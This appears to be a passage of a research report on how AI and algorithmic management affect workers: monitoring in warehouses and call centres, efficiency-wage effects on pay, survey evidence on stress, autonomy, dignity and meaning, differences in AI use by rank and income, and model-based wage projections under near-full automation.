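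The executive survey is indirect evidence of which effect is stronger. Executives expected routine clerical jobs to fall by 2.2 percentage points as a share of the workforce between 2025 and 2028, and skilled technical jobs to rise by about 1.4 points. The remaining jobs, including managerial and creative ones, would therefore have to gain about 0.8 points together. Executives also described AI as enhancing management more often than replacing it. These answers do not suggest a plan to cut management jobs, but the respondents were managers themselves and had little reason to predict their own replacement.

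Other results also suggest that AI has so far affected people lower in the hierarchy. In the American study by Azar and colleagues, starting pay in occupations exposed to AI fell most for junior positions and did not fall measurably for senior ones. Danish firms that adopted AI reduced hiring mainly among people under 30. Neither study separates managers from senior specialists. If firms hire fewer juniors for several years, they will eventually need fewer supervisors, so cuts in middle management could come later.

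## How AI is used to direct and monitor workers

Software now does part of a supervisor's job, which is one reason a manager can oversee more people. It can assign tasks, set shifts, track and rate work, and trigger a warning or dismissal. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Some of it uses AI, but much of it follows simple rules, such as sending the next call to the adviser who has waited longest. Algorithmic management first became familiar through ride-hailing and delivery apps and has since spread to ordinary employers.

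### From instructions to dismissal

The table shows how each function typically works in a warehouse or a call centre.

| Function | Data that go in | Decision that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Orders and shelf locations, or the reason for a call | The next item to fetch, or the script to follow |
| Scheduling | Expected orders or calls, and who is available | Shifts and breaks |
| Monitoring | Barcode scans, location, call lengths, recordings | A record of speed and absences, with warnings |
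| Rating | That record, customer reviews, supervisors' checks | A score, a rank, sometimes a bonus |
| Discipline | Scores compared with targets | A warning, a lost shift or a dismissal |

Warehouse workers usually collect a handheld barcode scanner at the start of a shift. *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* describes how the scanner assigns their tasks, sets goals, records completed work and gives feedback, and how managers rely on the same data to judge productivity. Lind, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) report in *(Un)healthy algorithms?* that some Swedish warehouses send instructions through headsets. Workers who fetch items can report that one is missing, but they cannot easily argue for a better route because only the system has all the orders.

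Call-centre staff have similar trouble with scripts. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 people in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023, all of whom worked for the telecoms company BT or the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. One BT adviser knew nearly all the procedures but still had to follow a script, which made calls longer even though managers wanted them shorter.

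Schedules are probably easier to contest, because workers see them in advance and a manager can change them. But once the shift starts, the schedule is also used to measure performance. BT tracks "adherence", or how closely an adviser keeps to the timetable. Starting at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lowers the score, and so does a call that runs into a break. If the target were 96%, an adviser could be off schedule for only 19 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and four calls that each overran by five minutes would exceed that.

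Workers can dispute monitoring data only if they know the data exist. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on AIM-WORK, a European Commission survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only about half of the monitored workers said their employer had explicitly told them about the monitoring. Some managers deliberately don't tell staff. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, an operations manager at a construction company did not tell staff that GPS tracked their vehicles, because the news might make them anxious. Other workers in the study said that not knowing made them anxious. Employers may also find new uses for monitoring data, such as measuring speed with data from a system they installed for safety.

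Ratings combine several records of a worker's performance. At Teleperformance in Greece, bonuses depended on two evaluations a week and on statistics such as the number of calls, and managers ranked staff in league tables. A worker can object to one evaluation but has little influence over which statistics count. *It's Always a Losing Game* reports that one worker did not know how the employer calculated the score, and another said everyone at work could see everybody's scores.

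Workers with low scores can lose their jobs without being formally dismissed. Grace, who worked at BT, told Dencik and colleagues about an older adviser who listened to customers first and did the paperwork afterwards. The adviser's cases took too long, and the company eventually managed the adviser out. In AIM-WORK, 7% of workers said software could cancel their shifts if their ratings fell too low.

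### Do workers blame the software?

Many of the call-centre workers said their main problem was with managers, company culture or the business model. "It's the supervisor", said Eleni at Teleperformance, "it's not from a computer." BT staff said that some supervisors ignored small lapses while others, using the same system, pursued every one. A bored manager might pick a new statistic to watch. One adviser had heard from someone senior in human resources that a manager who wanted to get rid of a person could always find something on the system. Joe, who had supervised staff at BT, said the pressure started with directors, whose priorities changed every month.

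Others objected to the technology. One described each new system as another layer of stress, and several found constant measurement dehumanising. The interviews can explain these complaints but can't show how common they are, because the researchers recruited many of the BT staff through their union and the Greek interviewees through personal contacts.

The manager and the software can both be to blame when monitoring is used against workers. A hostile supervisor used to need a witness to prove that someone took long breaks, but now has a timestamp for each one. A better supervisor would ignore most of the timestamps, and software that recorded less would give a hostile supervisor less to use.

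### Why monitoring affects pay

Monitoring can lower pay even if employees work as hard as before. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models firms that cannot watch their staff all the time. An employee who slacks saves effort but risks dismissal, and dismissal is no threat if the next job pays the same. Firms therefore pay a premium, known as a worker rent, to give employees something to lose. Closer monitoring can reduce this premium because slacking is more likely to be caught.

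Suppose working hard costs an employee the equivalent of $4,000 a year in effort, and a firm catches someone who slacks once a year on average. Slacking doesn't pay if losing the job would cost at least $4,000. If the firm catches slackers twice as often, a loss of $2,000 is enough. The premium, measured as pay above unemployment benefit and the cost of effort, has to make the job worth that much more than being unemployed:

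premium = effort cost × (rehiring rate + separation rate + interest rate) ÷ detection rate

A rise in any of the three rates in the brackets makes a job less valuable to keep. A worker loses less from being dismissed if they would soon find another job, or if their job would probably have ended anyway. A higher interest rate makes future pay worth less today. If finding a new job takes six months on average (a rate of 2 a year), jobs last five years (0.2) and the interest rate is 5%, the premium is $4,000 × 2.25 ÷ 1, or $9,000 a year, and doubling the detection rate would cut it to $4,500.

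| What changes | Yearly premium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $9,000 |
| One firm doubles detection | $8,500 |
| All firms double detection | $4,500 |
| All firms double detection, and new jobs take four months to find | $6,500 |
| All firms double detection and demand 25% more effort | $5,625 |

A single firm that buys the monitoring software can cut pay by only $500, because its employees could soon find work at other firms that still pay the old premium. Pay falls much more when most employers monitor. Studies that compare monitored workplaces with unmonitored ones would therefore miss most of the effect on pay, just as they miss a general fall in workers' outside options.

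The fourth row allows for firms hiring more people because labour is cheaper, which in this example lowers unemployment from about 9% to 6%. Dismissed workers then find jobs faster, so firms have to restore part of the premium. Existing employees still lose $2,500 a year, but some unemployed people gain a job. In the last row, pay includes an extra $1,000 for the harder work but is still $2,375 lower than before.

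The model is theoretical and greatly simplified. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that a worker who slacks produces nothing. A working paper published by the FTC, the US competition regulator, drops this assumption and finds that if slackers produce enough, everyone slacks in equilibrium.

Monitoring software may also fail to detect when workers are idle. Some Teleperformance workers in Greece put heavy objects on their keyboards or moved the mouse every few minutes to appear busy. False alarms weaken the threat of dismissal too, because people have less reason to work hard if they may lose their jobs anyway.

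### The case for monitoring

Monitoring can help workers as well as employers. If a firm can measure output, it can reward the people who produce most, and colleagues no longer have to cover for someone who does little. Lind and colleagues cite research in which workers thought software allocated tasks more fairly than a person did. They also note that safety specialists hope to use the data to detect hazards and burnout. The law sometimes requires monitoring in finance and transport. According to a Swedish union's survey of warehouse workers, reported in UNI Europa's *We must negotiate algorithms*, staff learn to do more skilled tasks when digital systems work well.

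The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Managers said algorithmic management often improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, but they also worried about unclear accountability, logic they could not easily follow and weak protection of workers' health. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), from the managers' federation CEC European Managers, argues that managers remain responsible for what such systems do, which is hard to put into practice if they can't explain the results.

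These are opinions of people who chose or use the tools, so they are weak evidence of how much output rises. A review cited by Lind and colleagues found that employers mainly use algorithmic management to control workers and seldom to support them. Some of the promised benefits may depend on employers using the data differently.

### How common it is and for whom

Most firms in the OECD survey used some algorithmic management. The share was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of American firms used at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool in the survey, while most European firms used three to five and most Japanese firms only one. The survey defines algorithmic management broadly enough to include digital records of working hours, and it counts a firm even if the tools affect only a few employees.

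Workers report much lower figures. The most common practices in AIM-WORK were digital tracking of working hours (37% of EU workers) and of entry and exit (36%). Employers monitored the calls or emails of 12% and the computer use of 11%. The survey also asked about eight management tasks that software performs with little or no human input. The table compares all EU workers with 69 call-centre workers, a group too small for differences of a few points to be meaningful.

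| What software does | All workers | Call centres |
|---|---|---|
| Sets hours or shifts | 24% | 24% |
| Assigns tasks | 21% | 35% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% | 16% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | 32% |
| Gives instructions | 10% | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts after low ratings | 7% | 7% |
| Sets the pace of work | 5% | 15% |
| Assigns work by customer rating | 4% | 16% |

A second EU survey, also from 2024, gives a similar figure for tasks but a lower one for hours. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 18% of employees said that a computer program allocated their tasks, 19% that one monitored their performance, and 10% that one determined their hours. AIM-WORK asked instead about shifts allocated through a device such as a phone, so some of its respondents may have counted rosters that a manager drew up and sent through an app.

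Among occupations in AIM-WORK, machine operators and drivers face the most algorithmic management, with an average of 1.19 of the eight practices, followed by clerks with 1.14. Professionals and managers report about 0.9, although some managers may have described systems they use on other people. Workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, report 0.69, probably because they use fewer digital tools. People whose only digital tool is a phone or other mobile device have the highest average of any group, 1.62.

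Operators and drivers are the workers most likely to take direction from software, and clerks are the most likely to be evaluated by it. Employers track the vehicles of 60% of lorry drivers, compared with 8% of all workers. Algorithmic management therefore covers much of the working class, but it does not cover many of the lowest-paid manual workers.

The use of software and cameras to direct and monitor workers varies widely between countries. Software assigns tasks to 40% of workers in Poland, 22% in Germany and 7% in Greece. Cameras monitor half the workforce in Romania and 5% in Germany. German works councils, which represent employees inside firms, have limited some of these systems, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the low German figures. But weak unions can't fully explain heavy use, because algorithmic management is slightly more common in workplaces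 that have a union.

### Effects on stress, autonomy and health

Single practices are only weakly related to working conditions in AIM-WORK, but the differences are clearer when employers combine practices. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguished two groups of workers. One group, typically in offices, has its computer activity tracked and its performance rated by software. The other, typically in transport or industry, has its physical location tracked and its work directed by software. The table shows how far each group is from the average worker, in standard deviations. The first two rows are averages of the study's smaller groups, weighted by size.

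| Type of control | EU workers | Stress | Autonomy | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tracking and automatic rating | 9% | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Location tracking and automatic direction | 7% | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| All four | 2% | +0.21 | −0.27 | −0.44 |

A gap of 0.27 standard deviations is moderate. If autonomy follows a bell curve, about 60% of all workers have more autonomy than the average worker subject to all four kinds of control.

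The pay column can't be used to test Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, because drivers may earn less than bank staff for many reasons other than monitoring, and the table does not adjust for occupation. Such adjustments can change the result. For example, office workers whose employers track and rate them have slightly less autonomy than those under little or no digital control, but most of that gap disappears after accounting for country, sector, occupation and other differences.

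Two 2026 Commission papers use the same survey to examine these links further. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that algorithmic management goes with less autonomy, fewer opportunities to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest when software directed how people did tasks or how fast they worked, and they grew when employers combined several practices. The Joint Research Centre's *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) found that the harm was almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while results in Western countries were generally neutral. It attributes the difference to labour-market institutions, such as collective bargaining, that protect workers in the West. This is plausible, but the two regions also differ in their industries and in how intensively firms use the tools. In most Central and Eastern countries, the share of workers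 under all four kinds of control is well above the EU's 2%, and in many it is between 5 and 10%.

Western workers are not always protected, though. In *Computer in Command*, Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mainly in warehouses, customer service and telemarketing. About 42% thought or knew that a computer monitored how fast they worked, 34% thought or knew that one allocated tasks, and 15% had a leaderboard at work. Workers who faced more algorithmic management reported less autonomy and trust, more stress, heavier workloads and greater fear of losing their jobs. Bowdler (2025), in a journal editorial, notes that stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those without it. The Commission's neutral average for Western countries may hide such results because it covers every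 industry.

In Sweden, the survey covered warehouse workers. About 90% of them faced some form of algorithmic management, according to FES (2024), a German foundation that helped to publish the survey. As in the other countries, workers had less autonomy and trust and more stress where software controlled more of the work, according to FEPS's summary of *Computer in command* (2024).

Across the four countries, algorithmic management was not associated with lower autonomy, trust or job satisfaction where employees had a strong influence on company decisions. Clear explanations from managers also reduced the harm. But workload, stress and job insecurity were higher under algorithmic management regardless of how much influence employees had. A say in how the system works may protect workers' discretion without reducing their workload.

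The link between management software and workers' health depends on what the software does. Eurofound reported that performance monitoring had the strongest link with poor health. In jobs that were already demanding, monitoring was associated with more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. Automated task allocation neither eased nor worsened the strain of such jobs. Automated scheduling may have eased it slightly, perhaps because it makes hours more predictable.

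In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (2025), Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues report on a 2024 survey of 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers. They compared workers who reported a high level of algorithmic management with those who reported little or none, adjusting for age, income, job tenure and other differences. Serious psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among workers reporting a high level, and accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common. Frequent pain and headaches were also more common. The pattern was less consistent among warehouse workers than among drivers.

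The accident figure is evidence against the claim that monitoring makes work safer, but it is imprecise. Only 84 people were in the high group, and the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 3. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may have attracted people with complaints. Hazardous, hurried workplaces may also install more tracking, so the software may not have caused the accidents. About a quarter of the workers born outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were in the high group, compared with 6.6% of the others.

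None of these surveys followed the same people before and after their employer introduced the software. A study that did could separate the effect of the software from the effect of the jobs where employers choose to install it, especially if it also recorded pay, output and accidents.

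## Autonomy, dignity and meaning at different levels of the workplace

People at the top of a firm usually choose which AI systems it buys, and people lower down have to work with them. The same system can therefore make a director's day more interesting and a clerk's day duller, even if nobody's pay changes. Researchers study these effects using four overlapping ideas: dignity, autonomy, meaning and job satisfaction.

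### Two accounts of dignity at work

In *Dignity at Work*, the sociologist Randy Hodson described dignity as self-worth, self-respect and the respect of others. He compared 84 book-length accounts of workplaces, each based on at least six months of observation. According to *Dignity at Work, Working with Dignity* (Smith, 2016), Hodson identified four threats to dignity: abuse by managers, overwork, limits on autonomy, and the contradictions of employee involvement, such as when a firm asks staff for ideas and then ignores them. Workers can defend their dignity, for example by resisting bad treatment or taking pride in work that managers overlook.

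The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that dignity also depends on who holds power and whether they have to answer for it. She calls a workplace a "private government" when managers can give orders and punish disobedience, while employees have no say in the orders and no right to an explanation. She told Burghgrave (2017), in *Where Despots Rule*, that humiliation, dangerous conditions and penalties for off-duty conduct matter in themselves, apart from pay and benefits. In the conclusion of her book *Private Government*, quoted by the website Philosophy Break, she calls for workers to have an institutional voice and some share in workplace decisions.

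The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have this kind of authority. They compared telling an employee to type a letter to telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell, because either side can end the relationship. Anderson replies that ending it usually hurts the employee more than the firm, and that the next employer will have the same powers. The economists' argument is much weaker for people with few job offers than for people with several. In Azar and colleagues' American data, people in occupations exposed to AI have been moving to other employers less often.

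The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same AI system. Suppose software sets shifts accurately and politely but gives no reasons. Nobody has insulted or overworked the staff, so their dignity might be largely intact by Hodson's definition. By Anderson's definition they lack dignity because they cannot find out why they got a bad shift or challenge it. A human manager who refuses to explain is no better, and software that shows its rules and allows appeals could improve on that manager.

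### How dignity differs from autonomy, meaning and satisfaction

Workers have autonomy when they control how, when and in what order they work. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) describes work as meaningful when people find it significant, worthwhile and useful to some larger purpose. Job satisfaction is a broader judgement that also includes pay, conditions and rewards.

A home-care aide could have some of these without the others. The aide may find it meaningful to help an old person stay at home and be satisfied with the pay, but have little autonomy because an app fixes the order and length of every visit. A manager who is respectful and notices good work supports the aide's dignity in Hodson's sense. But if that manager can cancel next week's visits without giving a reason, the aide lacks dignity in Anderson's sense.

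Earlier research by Nikolova and Femke Cnossen found that autonomy, competence (mastery and the use of one's skills) and relatedness (relationships with colleagues, managers and clients) together explain about 60% of the differences in how meaningful people find their work. Relatedness mattered most. *Robots in the Workplace*, a philosophical analysis, adds purpose and recognition, and argues that a machine can strengthen or weaken any of the five. An AI tool that leaves people free to plan their own day could still make their work feel less meaningful if it leads them to stop talking to colleagues.

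### One tool in three jobs

Suppose an insurer installs AI that drafts letters to customers about their claims. A clerk used to write 20 letters a day at 20 minutes each. Checking a draft takes 8 minutes, so the insurer raises the target to 50 a day, which fills the same 400 minutes.

| | Head of claims | Team supervisor | Claims clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the tool | Yes | May give an opinion | No |
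| Sets the target | Sets the budget | Turns it into letters per day | Has to meet it |
| Gets credit for the saving | Reports it to the board | Some, if the team meets its target | Little, because AI wrote the drafts |
| Answers for a wrong letter | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, as the person who approved it |
| Can refuse to use it | Yes | Within limits | Only by risking the job |

The clerk now reads drafts all day and uses few skills beyond spotting mistakes. The head of claims may use the same software to summarise reports but ignore it when thinking through a difficult case. The insurer could improve the clerk's position without changing the software. It could give clerks a say in the target and, like the head of claims, let them do the difficult work themselves and leave the dull letters to the software.

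Getting credit for their work seems to matter most to people whose standing rests on their expertise. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024: eight in IT, eight doctors, and eight service workers, including waiters and a cook. The IT staff and doctors expected AI to improve their hours but lower their social image, because outsiders would wrongly assume that AI did most of the work. The service workers expected no better hours but thought that working with AI would raise their status. All of them were guessing about an imagined future, and only two of the service workers had tried ChatGPT.

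Ghosh and colleagues also cite experiments in which people found work more meaningful when they saw AI as a teammate and less meaningful when they saw it as a superior. In another study they describe, an organisation automated its simple customer-service tasks. The staff spent more time on emotional support, which they found meaningful, but they lost the easy tasks that had given them a rest. A manager who plans their own day can take a break after a hard conversation, while call-centre staff often have to take the next call.

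### Who uses AI, by rank and income

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that, in a Gallup panel of American workers, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 27.4% in early 2026. The panel included 33,743 workers. The table gives that share by rank. An individual contributor is an employee who manages nobody.

| | 2023 | End of 2025 |
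|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders | 16% | Low 40s |
| Project managers | 11% | Mid-30s |
| Supervisors | 13% | About 30% |
| Individual contributors | 8% | Low 20s |

In early 2026, the share using AI frequently was still in the low 40s percent for senior leaders and the low 20s for individual contributors. The gap had grown from 8 percentage points in 2023 to about 20, but the ratio had hardly changed, because leaders were already about twice as likely to use AI often in 2023.

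The gap in frequent AI use between higher- and lower-income households has grown. In 2023, frequent use was between 8% and 11% in most income groups. By early 2026, it was nearly 46% in households with at least $180,000 a year and about 19% in those with less than $48,000.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. About 57% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations used AI frequently. The share was in the low 20s in office and administrative jobs and below 15% in transport and personal care. Clerical tasks are among the easiest for AI to do, yet clerical workers use it much less than programmers.

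These figures count people who use AI themselves and probably miss many whose managers use it on them. A warehouse worker could truthfully answer that they never use AI even if an AI system sets their shifts. Low use among working-class employees therefore doesn't show that their jobs are unaffected by AI.

A June 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,533 American adults in the workforce found a similar divide, with 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers using AI at work at least monthly (Groundwork Collaborative, *AI at Work*, 2026). Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll, so the choice of questions and emphasis deserves some caution, but the figures on use fit Gallup's.

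### What robots did to autonomy and meaning

Industrial robots have a longer research record than generative AI. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined surveys of workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on robots in 14 industries across 20 European countries. Its instrumental-variable method tries to isolate the part of robot adoption that working conditions did not influence. Doubling the number of robots per worker lowered workers' sense of meaning by 0.9% and their autonomy by 1%.

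The number of robots per worker rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* calculates that this reduced the average worker's sense of meaning by 3.4% and their autonomy by 4%. The calculation treats the rise as almost four doublings, but a 389% rise is only about 2.3 doublings. If every doubling has the same effect, both losses are closer to 2%. On the study's scale, a 3.4% loss of meaning is about a sixth of a standard deviation and a 2% loss about a tenth, so the effect is small either way.

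Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and the loss was larger for less educated and low-skilled workers. People who worked with computers, and who probably programmed or oversaw the robots, lost none. The sense that work was meaningful fell by similar amounts whatever people's tasks, skills or education. Controlling the robots seems to have preserved workers' autonomy but not that sense of meaning.

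*Robots, meaning, and self-determination*, the version published in *Research Policy*, covers 13 industries and also finds harm to relationships at work, but none to workers' sense of competence. Both versions measure robots by industry, so they cannot distinguish people who work beside a robot from colleagues who do not. The researchers are unsure whether the results apply to generative AI, which affects more skilled work.

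### Which tasks AI takes over

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI will take over the dull parts of office jobs, as many workers hope it will. In the study, 202 American workers rated 171 tasks they knew well on questions such as whether the task made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. The language model GPT-4o, playing the part of a worker, then rated 10,131 tasks.

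The tasks most exposed to AI scored higher on agency, happiness and creativity. Less exposed tasks depended more on empathy, meeting people and building relationships. If AI takes over the exposed tasks, people could lose some of the work they like best.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The creativity result disappeared when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, although the results for agency and happiness held. They measured exposure from patents, which describe what inventors hope a machine will do rather than how employers use it. The comparison also covers only work done mainly on computers.

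The main check on the language model is only modestly reassuring. Adding the model's ratings to the workers' ratings raised a score of agreement by 0.108, but adding them in shuffled order raised it by 0.079, so most of the improvement is not evidence that the model judges tasks as workers do.

A job's exposure to AI also doesn't determine who decides which tasks to hand over. A senior designer who enjoys sketching can keep doing it and let AI write the invoices, but a junior designer whose manager wants AI sketches by noon doesn't have that choice. The people who build the tools also have their own preferences. Ranjit and colleagues found that the 197 developers they surveyed wanted AI to be polite, strict and imaginative, while workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical.

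*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, reports that professional and technical staff increasingly supervise AI's output instead of producing the work themselves. Jobs supervising automation vary widely. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace do interesting, well-paid work overseeing automated systems, while people who monitor factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Generative AI is creating a similar range, from tedious checking of AI text to skilled work interpreting and troubleshooting information.

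Employees in the MIT study had considerable discretion over how they used AI and could often shape its effect on their daily work. This is encouraging, but the study mainly describes changes for professional and technical workers, who already tend to have more discretion. A claims clerk with a target of 50 letters a day would probably have less.

### Burnout and employers' plans for AI

Makridis also compared how workers felt with how often they used AI and whether they said their employer had communicated a clear plan for it. Only 26% said their employer had done so, up from 15% in 2024. The table shows, in standard deviations, how frequent users differed from people who rarely or never used AI. The last two columns cover people for up to two survey rounds before and after they changed employer.

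| | All workers, no clear plan | All workers, clear plan | Job changers, no clear plan | Job changers, clear plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.24 | −0.02 |

Job changers who used AI often without a clear plan were considerably more burned out and less satisfied. With a clear plan, frequent use made almost no difference to burnout or satisfaction. A good plan therefore seems to protect them from harm, but there is no sign in these figures that AI made their work better.

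This pattern could arise even if AI causes no burnout. People who move to a more demanding job may use AI more and tire more quickly. Workers who like their managers may be more likely to say that the plan is clear, and Makridis finds that those who trust their leaders or get regular feedback do say so more often. The estimates for job changers use fewer than 4,000 observations. When Makridis followed the same people over time in the whole panel, a clear plan no longer weakened the link between frequent use and burnout. Among AI users, a clear plan was still associated with higher engagement, by about 0.06 standard deviations.

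Even so, the result matters for junior staff, because senior leaders write the AI plan, and a clerk who gets AI without guidance has to work out alone which uses the firm allows and who is responsible for mistakes.

### How people judge AI supervision

Nikolova's experiment tests whether a human supervisor can make AI monitoring more acceptable. In late 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a new safety system. The system watched for faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Nikolova randomly varied whether trained supervisors, AI or both did the monitoring. The table shows how ratings under AI and joint monitoring differed from those under human monitoring, in standard deviations.

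| Respondents' rating of | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| The worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| How meaningful the worker finds the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How socially useful the worker finds the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Effectiveness in improving safety | No clear difference | No clear difference |

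Nikolova had expected a human supervisor to soften the effect of AI, but the two columns are almost identical. Respondents may have objected to constant monitoring by a machine, which a supervisor does not stop. The descriptions said human supervisors would also monitor continuously, but respondents may have assumed that people sometimes look away.

The effect of AI supervision on dignity was about three times its effect on job satisfaction, so a firm that asked only about satisfaction could miss most of the objection. Nikolova added the questions on dignity and privacy to the analysis afterwards, which makes them weaker evidence than the planned tests. Respondents did not think the worker deserved higher pay under AI supervision. If employees feel the same, firms will not have to raise wages to make up for the loss, and it will not show up in wage data.

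These findings concern an imaginary worker. The respondents' average age was about 55, and fewer than half of them were working themselves. They were also judging a system meant to prevent accidents, and might have judged one that measured speed more harshly.

### Fears and measured changes

In the Ipsos poll, 51% of American workers said that AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, with little difference by income. Because that answer combined job losses with pressure, it is unclear which one people had in mind.

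People were less pessimistic about their own jobs than about work in general, and their answers varied more with income and education. About four in ten of those earning more than $100,000 thought AI would improve their job. So did 46% of college graduates, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. Among workers earning less than $50,000, just over a fifth expected AI to make their job harder or less fulfilling, and 10% expected it to replace them. Together, these two groups make up roughly a third of those workers, half the share who expected work in general to get worse.

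Studies of people who already work with AI find smaller effects. According to Nikolova's summary, Giuntella and colleagues found that working with AI lowered Germans' job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations between 2000 and 2020, a third of the effect that Dutch respondents imagined. Physical strain also fell, and satisfaction with health rose slightly. Finnish research found no large effects on well-being. In a survey of nearly 5,000 British employees, people exposed to AI software reported more autonomy, more meaningful work and better career prospects, but also greater job insecurity.

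None of this shows that the fears are mistaken. The German data end before ChatGPT's release, and the British survey found only an association. People who use AI often had better jobs to begin with, as Danish pay records showed. Surveys of employees also leave out anyone who has already lost a job. In the Ipsos poll, 41% of unemployed workers said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of those in work. Some of the unemployed may be blaming AI for job losses that had other causes.

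The British results suggest that AI can improve the work itself while making the job feel less secure. Experience with AI does not seem to remove this worry. In the Gallup panel, workers who thought new technology would probably eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely than others to use AI often. Insecurity also affects dignity in Anderson's sense, because employees who doubt they could find another job are less free to refuse an order or challenge a decision.

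## What would happen to wages if AI could do nearly all work

Economists have studied the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AI and robots can do every job. No firm would then pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If a robot can clean an office for $12 an hour, a human cleaner can earn at most $12 an hour, and this ceiling falls whenever robots get cheaper. No such economy has existed, so economists can only use models, and small differences in assumptions lead to very different predicted wages.

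### What a worker is worth when machines can do everything

The ceiling need not be low. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any task with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing but is never unlimited. A chip that replaces a cook can't design drugs at the same time, so a cook who keeps working frees up something valuable. In the long run,

wage = output from one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

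Neither number depends on how much computing power the economy has, so the wage stops growing while output continues to rise. Suppose the computing power that replaces one worker produces $60,000 a year:

| Computing power per worker, in worker-equivalents | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
| 9 | $600,000 | $60,000 | 10% |
| 99 | $6,000,000 | $60,000 | 1% |

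The ranking of jobs by pay could change. Machines need almost no computation to add up a column of figures but a lot to walk over rough ground, so a bookkeeper might end up earning less than a gardener.

People might keep doing some work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and customer support. Wages in these jobs would still be capped, because firms would automate the work if pay rose above the cost of using a machine.

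Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than before AI. If some of them founded a town without AI and worked as they used to, they could earn their old wages. So if the economy is already using everyone efficiently, they must earn at least that much outside the town. The argument fails if the town needs scarce land or energy, because it would have to bid for them against AI companies. Restrepo answers that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who rents.

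The comparison also starts from an economy with no computing power. Workers today earn part of their pay because they are scarce relative to a large stock of machines, and Restrepo's result would still allow them to lose that part.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how such a loss could happen. Their version of the task model ranks tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them, and automation moves from the simplest to the most complex. The table applies their equations to invented numbers. In this example, one machine does as much of an automated task as one person, everybody can do every task, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Wages are multiples of the wage with no automation.

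| Tasks machines can do | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Wage, 40 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises the wage at first because people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Later, the wage falls as too many people compete for the few such tasks that remain. Once the automated fraction of tasks reaches machines ÷ (machines + workers), some people have to do work that machines can also do, and everybody earns what a machine earns. This threshold is 80% with 4 machines per worker and about 98% with 40. Wages therefore depend on whether machines are built fast enough to keep up with automation, but when machines can do everything, the wage is 1.0 however many machines there are.

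The 40-machine column also shows how a few tasks that machines can't do can keep wages high. When machines can do 80% of tasks, people do the other 20% but receive 71% of all income, because those tasks are essential to production.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- Automation removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
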